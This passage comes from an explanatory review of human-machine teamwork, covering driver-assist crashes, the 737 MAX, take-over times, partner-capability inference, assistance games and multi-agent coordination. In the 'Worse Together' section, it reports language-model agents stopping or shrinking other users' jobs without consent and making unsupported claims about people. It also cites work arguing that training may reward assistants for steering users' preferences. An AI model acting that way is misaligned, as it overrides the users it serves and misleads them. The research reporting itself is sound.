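NTSB also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to limit speeding based on what the system can do and how complex the road is. Drivers could previously switch off emergency braking or set the car's speed-limit assistant to allow 20 mph over the limit. NTSB asked NHTSA to require better monitors, automatic crash notification, and data recording in all new cars with partial automation. It asked the Department of Transportation for design guidelines that include maximum speeds based on what the whole system can handle.

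Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, already has a stricter test for driver monitors. To earn its top ratings, a car must detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver probably reached that total, but he may have avoided a warning if he looked at the road for two seconds before the detailed recording began.

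### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two airliner crashes show the same kind of failure among trained professionals. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing expected pilots to respond to a fault in the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

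MCAS was an automatic trim function that Boeing added because the aircraft's larger engines could push its nose up in some conditions. It brought the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. It activated only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and a sensor indicated the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. MCAS was too simple to be an autonomous agent in any strong sense, but it acted on information the pilots did not have.

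On both flights, the sensor on the captain's side gave a false reading, about 20 degrees higher than the other sensor on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees higher on the Ethiopian one. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response. The Lion Air crew countered it more than 20 times in six minutes before they lost control.

The Indonesian investigators' final report, quoted in The Independent, found that the aircraft manuals and pilot training contained no information about MCAS and that this made the problem hard to diagnose. At one point the Lion Air crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which disabled MCAS. When they retracted the flaps, the nose-down movements resumed. A crew that knew MCAS didn't operate with the flaps extended would have had a reason to leave them out.

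Pilots had more information by the time of the second accident, but it was not enough to save the aircraft. On 7 November 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a false sensor reading, including repeated nose-down trim. It told crews to turn off the electric trim with two cutout switches and leave it off. The Ethiopian crew discussed these switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim, so they had to keep pulling back on the controls. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim was evidently back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

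Boeing was also wrong about how pilots would respond. Its safety assessment assumed that they would readily recognise an unwanted trim movement and immediately correct it. Boeing tested this assumption with pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor fault that caused the movement. In the accidents, the fault also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect the pilots' response.

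Boeing also expected pilots to recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, a fault with a known procedure. But MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts of about ten seconds and paused whenever the pilots used their trim switches, which may have made the movement look less like the fault they had trained for.

Missing information was only one cause of the Lion Air crash. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, reports that Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (Associated Press, 2019) notes that MCAS relied on a single sensor. The sensor that failed was second-hand, and nobody had tested it properly before installing it. It had malfunctioned the day before the crash, but the airline kept the aircraft in service. In the redesign that Boeing described after the Indonesian report, MCAS activates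 only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the control column. Boeing also promised new manuals and training, but the design changes protect even a crew that has forgotten what it read and practised.

### Automation surprises and common ground

In the 1990s, the human-factors researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how airline pilots worked with automated cockpits and described "automation surprises", in which a machine does something its operator did not expect or fails to do something the operator was counting on. One common cause is mode confusion, where the operator believes the machine is following one set of rules when it is following another. The Lion Air crew had the autopilot off and could reasonably think they were flying manually, but having it off was one of the conditions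 for MCAS to act.

The San Antonio crash involved a slightly different surprise, a 65 mph limit that changed what the car would do without any change of mode. Earlier in the trip, BlueCruise had twice switched from hands-free mode to one that requires hands on the wheel. Each time it showed an alert, and the driver took the wheel within two seconds. NTSB describes no similar signal for the 65 mph limit.

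In a 2004 paper on making automation a "team player", Gary Klein and colleagues set out what people and machines need in order to work together. Each must be able to predict what the other will do (mutual predictability) and redirect the other when priorities change (directability). Both must also maintain common ground, the things that partners know in common and can rely on each other to know. Partners can both know a fact without it being common ground. For example, if I know that you have seen the stopped car, but you don't know that I know, you may still swerve to avoid it just as I do.

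In *Human-Agent-Robot Teamwork*, Bradshaw, Dignum and colleagues (2012) apply these requirements to software agents as well as robots, and add observability, the ability of partners to see what each other is doing. They argue that designers have to build in such properties from the start because the properties affect how the machine makes decisions as well as what its screen displays. They compare automated help to a five-year-old helping with the dishes, since the adult does less washing but has to watch the child. In an experiment they describe, students played a block-stacking game with a software teammate. Giving the teammate more autonomy sometimes made it harder to understand and led to more breakdowns in coordination.

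The 737 MAX shows why these requirements depend on each other. The pilots could redirect MCAS with a switch, but it activated again after five seconds, which they could not predict without knowing the rule. On the flight before the Lion Air accident, another crew dealt with the same fault in the same aircraft. According to NTSB, the captain noticed the trim moving on its own and switched it off. He then switched it back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off for the rest of the flight. This test confirmed which system was responsible. The Independent reports that a third pilot travelling on the flight deck also helped. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed, altitude and control-feel warnings. NTSB's account does not say that he reported the automatic trim or how he had stopped it. If he did not, the most useful discovery of that flight never became common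 ground with the next crew.

### What a design must show, ask and confirm

These cases suggest that a machine most needs to show its partner what it will not handle, at the moment when this starts to matter. A sentence in the manual about stationary vehicles would have been better than nothing, but drivers may have forgotten it by the time they reach 66 mph. The machine should also show what it is about to do and how to stop it. For example, MCAS could have displayed a message saying that automatic trim was lowering the nose and where the cutout switches were.

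Where the machine cannot observe its partner's state directly, it has to ask, and the question must separate partners who are ready from those who are not. Suppose that 80% of drivers are attentive at a given moment and that 99% of attentive drivers pass the monitor's check. Distracted drivers pass 90% of the time, because a very short glance is enough. The probability that a driver who passes is attentive is then

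0.8 × 0.99 / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.90) ≈ 0.81.

The check has raised the machine's confidence only from 80% to 81%. If only 10% of distracted drivers could pass, its confidence would rise to 98%. Requiring a two-second look at the road would stop some distracted drivers from passing, but not one who is looking at a phone in the same line of sight.

A software agent's request for approval can have the same weakness. If the agent asks "Proceed?" before deleting files, a user who has misunderstood the request will probably click "yes" as readily as one who has understood it. If the agent instead lists the files, starting with the archive the user wants to keep, the two users have a reason to answer differently.

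Some cars involve the driver continuously by sharing the steering. The NTSB cites work by Fuchs and colleagues on these cars, which follow the lane less precisely. The driver can feel this and stays more involved. The benefit is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel.

Finally, the machine must confirm that its partner has taken over a task before it stops doing it, and must seek that confirmation early enough to act if the partner does not respond. BlueCruise's five-second timer was too slow for the Philadelphia road. If a driver had looked down just as the Elantra came into view, the first alert would have sounded at about the moment of impact. Where the view is that short, the machine needs a safeguard that does not depend on the driver responding, such as travelling more slowly.

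### Can more information make things worse?

The pilots in the 737 MAX accidents had plenty of warnings, but these did not point clearly to the action that mattered. The NTSB cites research showing that competing alerts can overload people and narrow their attention, so that they respond late or in the wrong order. It draws a parallel with Air France flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in 2009. French investigators found that the succession of failure messages had not helped that crew identify the problem quickly.

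Drivers may also come to treat warnings as routine when they get them often and almost always without any danger. In a study by Mueller and colleagues that NTSB cites, drivers using a partially automated system that required hands on the wheel received a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about once every three minutes at 65 mph. Ford has a similar concern about false braking, since drivers would soon find a system that reacts to every possible obstacle intolerable.

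This is a strong argument against adding more alerts, but a weaker one against telling people how the machine works. Pilots can learn about MCAS on the ground, where they have time to think, without adding to the alerts they face in an emergency. When a fault occurs, the NTSB wants aircraft systems to show crews the highest-priority action so that they don't have to work it out from the symptoms. This requires the system to identify the fault correctly, and a confident message about the wrong fault could be more dangerous than several confusing ones.

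Designers can also reduce how much people need to know. Below 65 mph, Ford's cruise control slows down for stationary vehicles if the sensors identify them as a hazard. Limiting hands-free mode to those speeds would make journeys slower, but drivers would have one fewer exception to remember and more time to react when the sensors miss something.

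## What goes wrong when partners differ in skill?

A driver who knows exactly what a car will do may still be too slow to react. Any joint plan assumes something about how quickly each partner can react, how much they can lift or how far they can reach. When two people carry a wardrobe downstairs, the one at the top can safely let go with one hand to open a door only if the one below can hold the weight. The wardrobe could crush a weaker partner, even if both people know the plan and want the same result.

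### Handing control back to a driver

Researchers have measured this problem for drivers who take back control from an automated car. Take-over time runs from an alert, or the appearance of a hazard, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button to take control. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 average times, from different groups and conditions, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

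The Ford in the San Antonio crash was travelling at 74.7 mph (33.4 metres per second), according to the NTSB. At that speed, a car travels 33 metres during each second of delay. Suppose the car alerts its driver 180 metres before a stopped vehicle, and the driver then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. Braking to a halt takes 33.4² / (2 × 7), or about 80 metres. The table compares a driver who takes the mean time with one who takes a standard deviation longer.

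| Take-over time | Distance covered before braking | Distance left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.72 s | 91 m | 89 m | Stops with 9 m to spare |
| 4.17 s | 139 m | 41 m | Hits the vehicle at about 52 mph |

A designer who tested this alert only with average drivers would conclude that it works.

Small differences between drivers can use up the safety margin. Zhang and colleagues found that using a handheld device added an average of 1.33 seconds to the time drivers needed to take over, or 44 metres at the Ford's speed. Drivers also responded a second faster in their second takeover in an experiment than in their first. Practised test participants may therefore look safer than a new owner would be in a first emergency.

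Age predicts take-over time less reliably. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* reports that older people generally take longer, but Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect, even though some of the experiments compared people in their twenties with people of about 70. Older drivers may compensate by driving more cautiously or by getting less absorbed in other activities.

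Drivers tend to use the time they have before taking over, for example to check their mirrors, so a long take-over time does not always mean that a driver is slow. The longest average, 19.79 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

### How much time is enough?

Some cars let the driver read or watch a film until the system issues a take-over request. The time budget is the time between this request and the point where the automation reaches its limit. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, found that researchers often allow distracted drivers seven seconds, while recommended budgets range from five to 15 seconds.

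Take-over times have a long tail of slow responses, so a time budget based on the average will be too short for some drivers. Zhang and colleagues found that a log-normal curve, which has such a tail, fitted their 520 average take-over times better than a symmetrical bell curve. If individual drivers varied in the same way, about one in 60 would need more than seven seconds to start braking or steering. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would give one in 630.

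The true share could be higher or lower, because averages hide differences between individuals. Nearly all the studies also used simulators, and their averages left out the drivers a designer most needs to know about, those who never responded.

Liang and colleagues propose adapting the time budget to the driver by adding a buffer to the driver's predicted take-over time. In the studies they compared, the mean take-over time was 2.65 seconds, and the recommended budgets left a further 6 seconds on average. The buffer allows for errors in the prediction and relieves the pressure on the driver. But if it is very long, drivers may take the early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

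A driver who takes back control quickly may also do it poorly. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links shorter take-over times to harsher manoeuvres, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. An emergency can produce both a quick reaction and a collision, so this link doesn't show that reacting quickly causes crashes.

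In *Highly automated driving*, Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025) used tests of memory, attention and coordination, together with age and driving experience, to predict which of 113 people would avoid a crash in a simulator. Participants read a text while the car drove itself at 110 km/h. The vehicle ahead then changed lanes, revealing a stationary vehicle eight seconds away, while two faster cars approached in the lane the driver might want to move into.

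The best model correctly predicted whether a driver would crash 70.79% of the time. In the earlier experiment that supplied the scenario, always predicting a crash would have been right 59% of the time. The model is far too imprecise to certify a driver as safe. Spatial working memory mattered most, followed by the ability to track a moving target by hand and annual mileage. Unexpectedly, people who were better at suppressing automatic responses were more likely to crash, perhaps because they concentrated too hard on the text.

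### When each partner overrates the other

*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a crash on a highway exit in October 2022. A car with driver assistance steered itself onto the curved ramp but did not slow down. The assistance then switched off without warning, and the driver reacted only just before the car hit the guardrail. The driver had relied on the car to handle the curve, but the system was designed so that the driver had to take over without notice.

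Li and colleagues then tested cars from two manufacturers on a closed track, on sharp curves and with a stationary obstacle ahead. The automation could fail in both situations, but neither car issued a take-over request in any test, though the cars gave other warnings in some tests. They estimate from the results that drivers need at least 4.12 seconds to take over braking and 1.87 seconds to take over steering.

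These figures are better read as a minimum than as a target, because they come from two young, experienced drivers who had been told about the tests beforehand. At the Ford's speed, a car travels 138 metres in 4.12 seconds, and a driver who isn't expecting trouble will probably need longer.

Practice helps drivers take over from an automated system faster, but it can also encourage the overreliance that the NTSB found in both BlueCruise crashes. A driver's experience with a system is therefore not a reliable measure of skill.

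### Carrying a load with a partner who has hidden limits

Robots can misjudge each other's abilities too, for example when a worn joint no longer moves as far as it should. In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether a robot could work out such limits by watching. A helper robot first watches its future partner and another robot carry an object with no obstacles in the way. The helper then takes the other robot's place, and the new pair has to carry an object around obstacles.

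The difficulty is that watching reveals only what the partner did. If it never bends a joint beyond a certain point, it may be unable to, or the task may not have required it. The other robot may also have made up for the limitation, so that the object still moved smoothly. The method therefore uses the actions of both robots:

1. It starts with a list of possible limits, such as a slow joint or a restricted range of directions in which the partner can push.
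2. For each possible limit c, it estimates how likely both robots' observed actions would be if c were true. It assumes that they usually, but not always, choose good actions.
3. It weights each limit by p(c) × P(observed actions | c), where p(c) is how plausible the limit was beforehand. This is a form of Bayesian inference.
4. It plans the new task using only movements that the inferred limits allow the partner to make.

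In the simplest setting, two agents push a rod from opposite ends on a flat surface, and there are 2,665 possible limits on the list. In the other two settings, two robot arms hold a beam, with fixed bases in one (172 limits) and mobile bases in the other (475). For the larger problems, neural networks estimate the scores because exact calculation would take too long. The table shows the share of obstacle tasks completed after the helper had watched eight demonstrations.

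| What the planner knows | Rod | Fixed arms | Mobile arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| True limits | 96.3% | 88.9% | 70.4% |
| Inferred limits | 92.6% | 85.2% | 63.0% |
| Nothing about this partner's limits | 51.9% | 0% | 25.9% |

The planner in the last row fails because both robots hold the same object. It chooses the helper's movement assuming that the partner will make a matching one. If the partner can't, the object doesn't go where the plan requires, and the helper replans from the object's actual position with the same false assumption. In one example, the planner chose a route that required the partner to reach a natural-looking pose beyond its limits.

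Easy tests can hide this problem. With no obstacles, the planner that ignored the partner's limits completed every rod task, probably because the direct route rarely needed a push the partner couldn't make. A helper trained instead to copy the robot in the demonstrations completed some tasks without obstacles but none with them.

The results are encouraging but rest on only 27 trials per method in each setting. Results with inferred and known limits differ by one trial for the rod, one for the fixed arms and two for the mobile arms. All trials were simulated with robot partners, and failure meant not reaching the goal in time, so the experiments did not measure injury. The method also assumes that the limits stay fixed, but a person's limits change as they tire from carrying a heavy beam.

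### Learning what a partner can do across tasks

A household robot could work with the same person on many chores. If the person always leaves a bulky object for the robot, they may be unable to lift it or may prefer not to. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, July 2026) describes a method that represents a partner as a list of yes-or-no abilities, such as whether they can pick things up in the kitchen. Because the list describes the person and not the task, the robot can reuse it for the next chore.

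After each task, the method generates 500 possible lists of the partner's abilities and plans how the team would have acted under each. It keeps the lists whose plans resemble what happened. The robot assumes the partner has any ability that appears in more than half of the lists kept so far.

In a simulated flat, the robot's estimates of its partner's 20 abilities were almost perfect after five tasks. The share of the robot's actions that the simulated human had to correct fell from about 75% to under 30% with a more able partner, and to under 5% with a less able one. In a simulated cooking game, the robot assigned its partner fewer impossible actions, but the rate of corrections hardly changed for two of the three types of partner. Several ways of preparing a dish were equally good, so knowing the partner's abilities was not enough to predict which one it would choose.

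Human players were harder to assess. Fifteen people played 225 rounds of the cooking game with certain actions disabled, and the researchers later ran the method on the recordings. It often ruled out the correct list of abilities because people did not follow the single plan it had generated. A second version, which compares each list with many plans, reduced the share of abilities misidentified from 46–75% to 27–39%, depending on which actions were disabled.

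That is a large improvement but still a weak result. Players who could not handle vegetables lacked three of the ten abilities, so assuming they could do everything would have been wrong about 30% of the time. The improved method was wrong 29% of the time for this group. The measure also gives equal weight to overrating and underrating a partner, although giving someone a load they can't hold is usually more dangerous than carrying it for them.

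In Ye and colleagues' carrying tasks, the improved version completed 55.6% of the tasks with a rod, 44.4% of those with fixed arms and 37.0% of those with mobile arms. With the rod, it succeeded in only one more trial than ignoring the limits altogether. The method tracks changes in the team's position but not each robot's actions, so it can fail to capture how one robot compensates for the other.

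Both versions also assume that the partner can correct the robot before a bad action takes effect. This is reasonable when the robot reaches for the wrong vegetable, but a person may not be able to correct a robot that has already let go of its end of a heavy load.

### Training with partners who have human limits

An agent can learn to expect too much of people if its training partners react too quickly. If a simulated partner corrects every mistake within a fiftieth of a second, for example, the agent may come to depend on corrections that no person could make that quickly. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) address this by giving the training partners human-like delays and limits on what they can perceive.

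Experiments from October 2026 use a game in which two players land a spacecraft. The agent controls the main engine and its partner controls the side thrusters, so neither can land alone. Each simulated partner acts on information that is 80 to 110 milliseconds old on average, needs more time to press a control, and then must recover before acting again. It also misses small changes in speed and tilt. The agent trains with 45 such partners, each with different limits.

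To check whether these partners behaved like people, the researchers had 20 newcomers play the game alone. The newcomers pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times per second, the limited partners 1.62 times, and simulated players without limits 6.12 times. On a statistical measure of difference across 22 features of play, the limited partners were closer to the newcomers than the unlimited players were. However, the difference between the limited partners and the newcomers was still about 3.5 times the difference between two random halves of the newcomer group.

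The agents then played with new simulated partners. Regardless of how they had been trained, all of them scored worst with the limited partners. Agents trained with conventional partners saved at different stages of learning averaged 280 points with new partners of that kind, but only about 183 with limited ones. Agents trained with limited partners averaged 203 with limited ones, although this comparison favours them because only they had trained with that kind of partner. When the researchers compared methods using partners that none of the agents had trained with, the new agents did about as well as the two strongest alternatives.

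The simulated limits cover only part of what makes people slow. Human players took 286 milliseconds to correct a tilt, more than twice as long as the limited partners. Those players were also concentrating on the game, whereas a driver looking up from a phone may need several seconds. No results yet show how well the trained agents work with people. Simmons and colleagues plan a study in which 100 participants will play alone and with agents trained by each of the four methods.

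## What goes wrong when partners want different things?

A partner who is strong enough to carry one end of a beam may still want to do something else. Most research on ad hoc teamwork leaves this out by giving the agent and its partners the same reward. The definition used by Mirsky and colleagues allows for private aims, and *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) assumes that partners' rewards may differ slightly.

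At work, people share some goals and not others. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives the example of software agents that represent different business units and have to compromise to meet a shared deadline. The compromise may be poor for everyone or leave one unit with most of the burden.

### Which goals are worth pursuing?

Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, model this with three sets of goals: those that reward the agent, those that reward at least one partner, and those that a single agent can achieve alone. The goals worth pursuing are

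agent's goals ∩ (partners' goals ∪ solo goals),

meaning goals that reward the agent and that either a partner shares or the agent can reach by itself.

Suppose a robot's job is to collect apples and plums, its partner's job is to collect plums and oranges, and a large crate takes two to lift. The robot should go for large crates of plums, which the partner also needs, and for small crates of apples or plums. It should ignore oranges and large crates of apples, because its partner won't help lift the apples.

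An agent can pursue goals that bring it no reward, wait for help that will not come, or work alone when a partner would have helped. To avoid these errors, it has to judge how far its goals overlap with its partner's, but in the model it receives only a noisy signal of the partner's goals.

Taylor-Davies and colleagues' learning method, GRILL, separates how to reach a goal from whether to pursue it. The way to reach an apple is the same for everyone, but whether to go for it depends on who else is there. GRILL starts with recordings of other agents, cut into pieces that each show the pursuit of one goal. It groups the pieces without being given the goals, and learns to imitate the actions in each group. It then learns by trial and error which goal to choose in which situation.

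The researchers tested GRILL in two simulated games. In one, a corner tile gives a reward of 1 to an agent whose goals include it, but only if both agents go there. A tile in the centre gives 0.2 and needs only one agent. Neither agent can leave a tile after reaching it. When the two agents' goals did not overlap, the centre was the right choice, but agents using each of the methods, including GRILL, went to the corners too often. Agents using a standard learning algorithm with no special provision for partners chose correctly less than 30% of the time.

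In the other game, agents collect three kinds of fruit, and some pieces take two agents to pick. GRILL pursued worthwhile goals more than 90% of the time, however much the goals overlapped, and earned more than all three alternatives, but it missed slightly more chances to cooperate than they did. A version that also learned to predict its partner's actions earned 5.5% more than plain GRILL when the signal of the partner's goals was fairly clear, and 142.6% more when there was no signal. These results come from pairs of simulated agents on small grids where each could see everything.

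An agent should decline to cooperate when its partner is unlikely to join in. If p is the chance that the partner goes to the same corner, going there has an expected reward of p × 1, so the agent should take the centre, which gives 0.2, whenever p is below 20%. In the game, an agent whose attempt fails only misses out on that 0.2. Lifting a beam is riskier because a partner who walks off halfway may leave the other injured. If a failed lift scores −9 and a successful one scores 1, the expected reward is p − 9(1 − p), which exceeds 0.2 only when p is above 92%.

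### Assistance games

An agent's job is often to help someone whose goal it does not know. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. The human knows θ, a quantity that represents what the human wants, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. At each step both act and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state of the world s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and θ.

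The robot thus receives the same reward as the human but does not know at first what is rewarded. This gives the robot a reason to learn what the human wants and the human a reason to teach it, although the designer has programmed neither as a goal. This also differs from imitation, because a robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn that the person wants coffee without coming to want it itself.

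In the paper's example, paperclips are each worth θ to the human and staples are each worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. The human can earn the most alone by making two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that expects people to maximise their immediate reward will then conclude only that θ is below 0.5, and will make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human earns 0.02 less from their own items but 4.1 more from the robot's.

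The gesture works only if the robot interprets it as intended. A robot that treats the single paperclip as a mistake will learn the wrong thing from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate the best pair of strategies for a human and robot who can agree on them beforehand, but leave open how two independent players would arrive at matching strategies, which is the problem strangers face.

For years researchers could solve such games only for a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help players build houses in Minecraft, where the goal could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. In simulation, a model of a human player placed or broke 158 blocks with the assistant's help, compared with 200 alone, and the pair completed more of the house. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant. When the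 assistant built the walls too high, a player broke one block, and the assistant inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. Learning this way depends on mistakes being easy to undo. The method also needs an accurate model of how people behave, and an assistant trained with a poor one could do badly with real players.

### When should an agent ask?

Suppose an agent is 90% sure which of two goals a person has. Acting on the right goal earns 10, acting on the wrong one costs 200, and asking costs 1. If it acts at once, it can expect

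0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11.

If the agent asks and the person answers correctly, it earns 10 − 1 = 9. Doing nothing earns 0, so acting without asking is the worst of the three options, even though the agent is probably right. Acting without asking would be better than asking only if the agent were more than 99.5% sure.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this comparison into assistants based on language models. The assistant imagines the answers it might get, estimates how much better it could act after each, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In simulated household tasks it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It also asked less when users could correct it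 afterwards. In the example above, if having to correct a wrong action reduced the outcome's value by 5, acting at once would be worth 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 9.5, slightly more than asking.

The users in those experiments were language models, however. Asking real people is less reliable, partly because they sometimes answer wrongly. If 5% of answers are wrong, an agent that always obeys the answer has an expected result of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 200 − 1 = −1.5. It does much better if it acts only when the answer agrees with its own estimate. It then acts correctly 85.5% of the time and wrongly 0.5% of the time, so its expected result is 8.55 − 1 − 1 = 6.55.

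People also tire of questions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announces a replacement for approval prompts, describes an experiment in which paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Asking more questions therefore makes later answers less reliable.

Even a well-chosen question can make people more likely to accept a faulty response. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. That half spent 55 seconds on average reviewing the assistant's response, compared with 81 seconds for the others, and accepted 52% of faulty responses unchanged, compared with 39%. They also accepted more of the correct responses.

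People who had answered questions were most likely to miss a fault in the subject they had been asked about. For example, the assistant might ask whether the user wants to install the lock personally, follow that preference, and still miss the requirement to have it installed within a week. People accepted 60% of responses with this kind of fault, and 43% of those with a fault elsewhere. Being asked may have convinced them that the assistant had understood them. Designers who rely on users to catch mistakes should therefore not assume that users will check as carefully after a question as before it.

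Finally, the original assistance game treats a person's preferences, θ, as fixed, but people change their minds. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that common training methods may then reward a system for influencing what a person wants. An assistant that steers its user towards goals it can easily satisfy would earn high reward without helping them.

### One agent for each person

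Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) show in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that people with different goals may have reason to mislead a shared robot about what they want, to get more of its help. One alternative is to give each person a separate agent.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this with five recent language models and 77 scenarios. In each scenario, several users made requests that competed for something they shared:

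- a computing budget too small for all the jobs of 4 to 16 researchers
- a queue for adding four users' software changes before a release deadline
- the full calendar of a clinic, where booking an urgent patient means moving a routine one
- a group food order or trip, in which one user has made a particular request.

In one arrangement, a single coordinator acted for all the users. In another, each user had an agent that at first knew only that user's request but could message the other agents. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, then Claude Sonnet 5.

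| What the users shared | Measure of success | Separate agents | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 30%, 12% | 64%, 32% |
| Software queue | Share of the best possible value | 81%, 78% | 92%, 93% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and routine patient rebooked | 70.5%, 65.3% | 84.3%, 74.2% |

With group orders and trips, the coordinator honoured the particular request about twice as often as the separate agents. Agents that could not send messages did far worse with the computing budget, reaching 7% and 2% of the best possible value. But in the clinic, where all the agents could read shared patient notes, teams without messaging matched or outperformed teams with it for four of the five models.

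The agents failed differently in each setting. In the computing-budget setting, many never acted, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to 16. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, so judging them by total value alone would have made the interference look like an improvement.

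Group orders often went wrong because of timing. Someone nearly always sent the particular request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the message available to it when it committed in only 47–67% of runs. A language model acting as judge also judged that Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 agents made unsupported claims about people in more than half of their runs. Paliskara and colleagues did not check its verdicts against human ones or establish that these claims worsened the results.

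Each failure needed its own remedy. For the computing budget, adding an agent that directed the others and ranked jobs by value raised the Claude teams' results above the coordinator's in groups of four and eight, but not 16. For the software queue, a leader that announced the priority order and dropped the last change raised the result to 97% for both models.

In the clinic, the researchers told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, to act on information from any caller, and to finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5. For group orders, they reran failed cases and blocked the agent from ordering until it had read its messages. With the block, 73.1% of these cases succeeded for Opus 5 and 62.3% for Sonnet 5. Without the block, 45.5% and 30.3% succeeded when rerun, so the block accounts for perhaps half of the apparent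 recovery. Letting only a leader place the order made almost no difference.

These instructions about procedure helped without changing what any user wanted, which suggests that much of the loss came from miscoordination rather than conflict. Some conflict remained, since the user whose software change the leader dropped got nothing and might reasonably have preferred an agent that refused to go along.

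A leader also needs authority over the other agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that when organisations bring their agents into a shared environment, no single organisation controls all of it, and their incentives may differ. A rule built into the shared platform, such as the one that blocks an agent from ordering while it has unread messages, may be easier to introduce than a leader because it doesn't require one user's agent to obey another's.

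### When the partner's reward is unknown

An agent may also have to support partners who never say what they are trying to achieve. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues presented a method for this, called STUN, in *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward* at the 2025 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The agents first train with simulated partners that have many different rewards, and learn one strategy that takes the partner's reward as an input. They also build a collection of examples that link behaviour to reward. When they meet a new partner, they estimate its reward by comparing its behaviour with these examples, then feed the estimate into the strategy without further training.

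The researchers tested STUN in simulated chases and in battles from the video game StarCraft, where partners ranged from cautious ones that protected their own side to aggressive ones that tried to do the most damage. On one battle map, STUN averaged 2.31 with 11 kinds of partner. The best strategy with a fixed style scored 2.07, and the best agent that was trained on many rewards but didn't estimate its partner's reward scored 1.80. On the hardest maps, the gain reached 50%.

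Zhang and colleagues also prove that acting on the single most likely reward does not guarantee the best result. In the asking example, an agent that considered only the most likely goal would expect to earn 10 and would act. Including the 10% chance of the other goal lowers the expected value of acting to −11.

When partners changed their reward every 20 rounds, STUN took five to ten rounds to adjust, so it spent a quarter to half of the time adapting. That delay may be acceptable in a game, but not when someone is working beside a machine that can crush a hand. The tests also included no people, whose goals may not resemble any of the rewards used in training.

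### Partners who sabotage the team

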